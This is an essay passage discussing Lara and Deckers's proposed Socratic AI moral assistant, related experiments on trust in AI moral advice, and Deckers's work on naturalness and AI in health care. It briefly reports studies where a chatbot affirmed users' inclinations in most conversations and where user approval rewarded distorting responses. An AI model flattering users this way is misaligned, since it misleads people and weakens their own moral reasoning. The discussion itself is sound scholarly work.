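In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the question with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more trustworthy and convincing than those who talked to a person did, as Lara and Deckers would have predicted. But they did not give more, with an average donation of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40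 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant.

However, the chatbot was far from Socratic. It affirmed what users were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged them outright. When the researchers asked it to make the choice itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20, but in conversation it suggested giving an average of about £37. A chatbot that challenged people might have had more effect, or might just have annoyed them. The experiment does show that people can find an AI adviser convincing without changing what they do, so their trust in it is not evidence that it motivates them.

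### Built-in values

Lara and Deckers want a system that isn't configured with the values of its designer or user. They also want it to hold people's beliefs to standards of "empirical, logical and ethical rigour", and it is hard to see how it could do both.

Their own argument about Geoff is that "it is good to be consistent" is a value judgement that a computer cannot reach by itself. If so, the designers of a machine that requires consistency must have put that value into it. Lara and Deckers also want experts in ethics to help configure the software, because concepts such as death, guilt and person have normative elements and several interpretations. Someone has to decide which interpretations Maria hears about and which theories count as the main ones. Later in the paper, Lara and Deckers themselves describe the system as "imbued with values".

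The best defence is that some values are procedural. Catholics, utilitarians and vegans can all accept that they should check their facts and avoid contradicting themselves, just as they can all learn from the same philosophy tutor. This defence works for most of the six functions, but not for one demand that Lara and Deckers make under logic. They say that someone who justifies one action by everyone's happiness, and another by respect for a person whatever the consequences, should supply a "meta-criterion" that reconciles the two. Many philosophers, and probably most other people, think that there are several basic duties and no master rule for ranking them. That view is a moral theory, so a machine that treated it as a logical error would be favouring rival theories. Lara and Deckers could drop the demand without weakening their proposal much.

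Questions can also convey values. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of a machine that asks, "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" The question favours the vegan pizza, though Deckers might well think it a good question to ask.

### Trust and deference

Lara and Deckers criticise auxiliary systems partly because people may defer to a reliable machine. Yet they want people to trust the assistant they propose more than human advisers, and they conclude that if users reason with such a machine, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult". If Maria trusts the assistant that much, she may drop her view as soon as it calls her argument a fallacy, without checking whether the assistant is right. She would still make the final decision, but users of auxiliary systems do too.

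Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested what makes AI moral advice persuasive. In one experiment, 663 people in Britain considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep an agreement to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 or sell it online for $300. An AI adviser then recommended the selfish option, giving some participants good reasons, some no reasons, and others absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and feel unappreciated if they sell too cheaply. The absurd reasons moved people away from the selfish option, but the good reasons were no more persuasive than a recommendation without reasons. Landes and colleagues infer that people defer to advice once it seems good enough.

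This is awkward for Lara and Deckers, who rely on good arguments to persuade people. In another of the experiments, the AI first gave some people sensible advice and others poor advice, and the researchers found no evidence that this affected how persuasive it was later. That casts doubt on the idea that a record of success would increase a machine's influence. Still, these systems told people what to do. The main reason to prefer a Socratic assistant is that it asks questions, and someone who has to answer a question cannot defer to it as they could to advice.

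People may not want a Socratic assistant, though. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users severely and systematically handed over their moral judgement in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average. A company that trains its chatbot to please users may therefore end up with one that gives verdicts. Lara and Deckers's complaint about auxiliary systems suggests that a better measure of success than approval is whether people reason better after they stop using the assistant than they did before.

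## Later work on AI and responses to the proposal

After the Socratic paper, Lara continued to develop the assistant. Lara and Deckers later recalled that Deckers spent some time on the more general question of what makes something artificial.

### Degrees of artificiality

In *On (Un)naturalness* (2021), Deckers argued that the distinction between natural and unnatural things is meaningful, though many scholars think it is either meaningless or morally irrelevant. He thought that nothing is completely unnatural, so the categories blur, but that we can still distinguish types of unnaturalness along a spectrum.

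In the textbook *Fundamentals of Critical Thinking in Health Care Ethics and Law* (2023), Deckers drew moral conclusions from how natural or unnatural things are. He considers something unnatural if human culture has affected it, and more unnatural the less likely it would have been to come about without people. He distinguishes three grades and normally puts genetic engineering in the most unnatural one. He thinks we have a *prima facie* duty to protect the integrity of nature, but not at all costs, because people cannot flourish without altering nature. Other things being equal, he finds an action more problematic the more it changes the purposes of a natural being. He therefore considers genetic engineering suspect but not always wrong. It might be right to use it against Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, unless a less unnatural treatment worked equally well.

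This argument cannot rest on likelihood alone, because bicycles could hardly have come about without people and nobody objects to them for that reason. The change to a living being's purposes matters more. For moral enhancement, this means that if a conversation and a brain implant could make someone equally kind, Deckers would have a reason to prefer the conversation, because it works through abilities the person already has.

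The textbook's opening chapter is more speculative. Deckers finds problems with both dualism and mechanistic materialism, the view that reality is matter working like a machine, and sketches panexperientialism as an alternative. He thinks that people's beliefs about what exists influence what they value, and vice versa. He says the ethical theory he defends there is compatible with giving every entity some value for its own sake, though it is then hard to decide how much value each one has.

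### An edited book, two conferences and a teaching resource

Lara and Deckers also edited *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, volume 41 of a Springer series on ethics, law and technology. It is dated 2023, but the hardback came out on 2 January 2024, and Deckers cites it as a 2024 book. It covers much more than moral enhancement, including sustainability and the moral status of AI. In *Review of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Intropi (2026) suggested reading the book partly as political philosophy about AI's risks to society and the need to regulate AI.

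Deckers took part in two conferences in this period, first at Chiba University in Japan and then at Newcastle University on 8 September 2023. He gives the programme of the second conference, which had eight talks, including one by Emma Gordon on Socratic AI, in *Artificial intelligence, health care, and ethics. A conference at Newcastle University* (2023).

Deckers's fullest statement on AI in medicine is *Learning resource on ethics, health care, and artificial intelligence* (Deckers and Nakazawa, 2024), a free teaching text in English and Japanese. It is mainly for students in the health professions and takes about three hours to work through. Deckers wrote it with advice from Eisuke Nakazawa, who translated it, and the Great Britain Sasakawa Foundation paid for it.

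### Opaque systems, care robots and sustainability

Some AI systems are opaque because companies want to protect trade secrets, and others because even their designers cannot explain what the system has learned. Deckers and Nakazawa give the example of liver transplants, for which British health workers already use a score that estimates how much each patient would benefit. Organs last longer when a newer AI system is used, but its designers do not understand how it achieves this. It is therefore unclear what a health worker should say to a patient who asks why someone else got the liver.

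Deckers and Nakazawa think the worker should admit to not knowing. If a trial has shown that the machine makes better decisions than a team of people without AI, the worker can say so, and should explain what "better" meant in that trial, for example that organs last longer or that patients suffer fewer side effects.

This is honest, but a trial shows only that the system does well on average, and the patient wanted to know about one decision. It also allows a kind of deference that Lara and Deckers had rejected for moral decisions. The two positions are consistent if the machine only predicts outcomes and people decide which ones to aim for. But a hospital that aims for the longest-lasting organs has already made a moral choice, perhaps at the expense of older patients, and the trial cannot justify that choice. Patients may not notice that it has been made. At the Newcastle conference, Jamie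 Webb reported that some patients trusted a system's ranking of them because they trusted the staff who looked after them, although the staff's kindness may have nothing to do with how the algorithm works.

Deckers and Nakazawa do not assume that patients should be told when an AI system finds pre-cancerous tissue they did not suspect. They point out that more diagnoses of thyroid cancer have not much improved the outlook for patients, and that a few cancers disappear without treatment. They want health workers to consider whether the news would help the patient or only cause anxiety. These concerns are a stronger reason for caution about looking for such tissue than for withholding a finding, since many patients would want to decide for themselves how much to worry.

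They accept that a care robot may be better than a person at lifting someone heavy out of bed, but doubt that it could show compassion, love or tenderness. It could imitate these qualities, and people might then come to misunderstand what human care is. The argument is persuasive against replacing a good carer, but less so where someone would otherwise have no carer, as may happen in a country like Japan, where relatively few young people must look after a growing number of old ones.

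In discussing sustainability, they ask whether companies exploit the workers who prepare data, and quote a comparison between the gains of Amazon's chief executive and the pay of cobalt miners. They also want AI to use less energy but do not expect efficiency to be enough, because cheaper computing encourages people to find new uses for it, an effect economists call Jevons's paradox. They cite an argument that AI is unlikely to be sustainable while the economy favours permanent growth. These points do not help a hospital decide which uses of AI are worth the energy and labour they require. A system that detects cancer early and one that writes advertisements may use similar amounts of electricity, but Deckers's own concern with health would give a reason to treat them differently.

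### Consciousness and blame

Deckers and Nakazawa leave open whether AI systems could become conscious. If they did, people might have to value them for their own sake and could no longer use them as they liked. This separates conscious things from other things more sharply than Deckers does in his textbook, where even a thing without consciousness may have some value of its own.

Deckers and Nakazawa are firmer about blame. Their text includes a picture of a trial, said to have taken place in 1457, in which a court convicted a sow of murdering a child and acquitted her piglets. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that AI systems now deserve some blame too, then go further, saying that AI systems cannot be blamed because they are not moral agents. Placing the burden of proof there supports only the more cautious claim that nobody has yet shown AI systems to be moral agents.

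Either way, health workers cannot excuse a decision by saying that the computer told them to make it. Deckers and Nakazawa also warn that designers may try to escape responsibility by blaming their products. But deciding that the machine is not to blame does not settle how to divide the blame among the people involved. If a doctor follows a system that has done well in trials, and it makes a mistake that no doctor could have spotted, it seems unfair to blame the doctor. If the company was also careful, perhaps nobody is to blame, though someone should still compensate the patient.

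### A monologue or a dialogue

To support their view of moral agency, Deckers and Nakazawa quote Takahiro Nakajima, who gave a paper at the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy in November 2024. Nakajima said that AI does not understand the meaning of what it writes "at all", and that "chatting with AI is ultimately a monologue, not a dialogue". They agree with him, which is surprising because Deckers had proposed with Lara that people should improve their moral reasoning through dialogue with a machine.

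The two views are compatible if a machine can help people think without meaning anything itself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of Sonja, a biologist whose colleague Rahij likes to joke that she has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij didn't know about the mistake, and Sonja would have learned just as much if she had misheard gibberish from a speech program. Similarly, Maria could discover a flaw in her view about begging because a chatbot asked "Why?", even if it understood neither the question nor her answer.

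Deckers also uses questions in his own teaching. In the 2024 text he often asks readers what they think, and he ends every chapter of the textbook with questions. These can be useful even though readers know they are not in a conversation. His view of machines had not changed, since the Socratic paper already denied that computers make moral judgements.

However, a printed question is the same for every reader, whereas the assistant is supposed to respond to what Maria says. It has to track what her words mean in order to notice that she has used "wrong" in two senses or that her conclusion does not follow. If it understands nothing, it can find a fallacy only by luck, and she has little reason to take its questions seriously. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think users need such a reason. Sonja usually laughs at Rahij's joke, but she would check her work if Billy, who knows a lot about statistics,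 asked the same question.

Deckers could solve the problem by accepting only part of Nakajima's remark. Chatbots now routinely point out ambiguous words and bad arguments, so they must respond to meaning in some way, but this does not show that they have feelings or mean what they write. The lack of feelings and intended meaning is enough to support his view about blame, and the assistant can still do its job without them.

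Even then, the conversation would lack what Maria would face if she talked to a man who begs. He could be hurt by what she said, and she would have to answer to him. Angus Robson argued at Newcastle that automation in health care can threaten such personal encounters, on which a moral community depends. The chatbot that Maier, Wong and colleagues tested usually agreed with people, which can also turn a conversation into a monologue in the ordinary sense.

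### Lara's comparison with a human teacher

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) compared an expanded version of the assistant, which he called SocrAI, with an ideal human teacher who uses the same Socratic method and can consult the same databases. He concluded that the machine would be better, provided that its designers took certain precautions and its conversational ability improved.

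Lara calls SocrAI an "Artificial Moral Agent", meaning only that it could apply principles of good reasoning to new cases without a person directing it. The term seems to contradict Deckers, but Lara says that SocrAI would have no consciousness or free will, so he gives no reason to blame it for anything.

He compares the machine and the teacher on teaching skill, neutrality and the power to motivate. As a teacher, the machine can process more information, monitor whether the user is tired or hungry, and work at any hour in many languages. Lara thought the human teacher was much better at conversation, and worried that the machine would at first cost too much for most people. Chatbots have since become fluent and cheap, which strengthens his case.

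On neutrality, he argues that machines lack the biased emotions that evolution gave us. Machines can still be biased without such emotions. Deckers and Nakazawa warn that a medical system may work less well for women because its designers relied on studies of male bodies, and a moral adviser could pick up prejudices from its data in a similar way.

Lara takes seriously the danger that users may become attached to the machine. He would give SocrAI no human or animal form and would not let it imitate the user's emotions, because that could make people dependent or easy to manipulate. This advice is safer than the suggestion he and Deckers made in the earlier paper that a personality like the user's might increase trust. Adam Brandt and Spencer Hazel raised a similar concern at Newcastle when discussing Dora, a voice assistant that makes routine clinical calls for several hospital trusts. They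 try to make its conversation natural while playing down its persona, since people who treat a machine as a person may tell it more than they would like.

Another objection is that a neutral assistant might only teach people to defend whatever they already wanted to do, as the sophists were accused of doing in ancient Greece. Lara replies that many popular moral views would fail a test of consistency, clear concepts and accurate facts. But some good views might also fail, and a well-informed and consistent egoist would pass. Lara can exclude the egoist only by adding that moral reasons must give equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. He regards this requirement as part of what morality is, but someone who thinks we owe more to our own family, or to our own species as Deckers does, may regard it as a controversial moral principle.

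Lara develops the earlier paper's arguments about motivation, which are that people care more about decisions they have worked for and that they trust machines. The first argument applies equally to a human teacher, so the machine's advantage has to come from trust and from virtual reality, which Lara would use to put users in someone else's position. To earn users' trust, he would let them stop the conversation at any time and ask where the machine got its information.

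In the lottery experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, greater trust in ChatGPT did not lead to larger donations, which is evidence against relying on trust. The experiment did not test Deckers's point about effort, because a chatbot that agrees with people requires very little effort from them.

The effort involved may also put people off. Lara admits that many users would not enjoy having their beliefs questioned, and that only those who share Socrates's belief in an examined life would want to take part. Those people probably examine their lives already, whereas a human teacher in a school can at least reach students who did not volunteer.

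### Expertise and authority

In the abstract for her talk at Newcastle, which Deckers includes, Emma Gordon asks whether people who reason with the help of Socratic AI can show genuine moral expertise, and whether such help should change how we identify moral experts. These questions matter even if the assistant works.

The answer to Gordon's first question may depend on what people can do without the assistant. If Maria can find the weak point in a new argument on her own after a year of practice, the skill is hers, just as if she had learned it from a tutor. If she can do it only with the assistant open, it is harder to credit her, although we don't usually say that surgeons lack expertise because they need instruments. Gordon's second question is perhaps more urgent, because we often judge people's moral expertise by how well they argue, and that becomes poor evidence once anyone can get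 help with an argument.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai defend the Socratic approach by distinguishing two ways of learning from someone. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she treats him as an authority. If he points to the window and she looks, she finds out for herself. They want artificial moral advisers to work in the second way, by helping users find things out for themselves.

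They give three reasons for this. Someone who understands why stealing from a friend is wrong can deal with new cases, but someone who has only been told that it is wrong may not be able to. People also owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because if everyone defers, nobody will notice when the authorities are wrong. And virtue takes practice, which people miss when they defer on moral questions.

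These are good reasons not to defer about everything. They are less convincing in an emergency, or for someone who knows their own judgement is poor. A man with a violent temper, for example, may do better to follow good advice now and work on understanding it later.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also recognise that asking questions is not enough to make a machine Socratic, because users can treat a pointed question as an order and a flat statement as something to think about. The result depends on the users' attitude, so the designer has to make the machine credible enough for people to listen to it but not so credible that they stop thinking. In experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett, good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, which suggests that keeping people thinking will be harder than getting them to listen.
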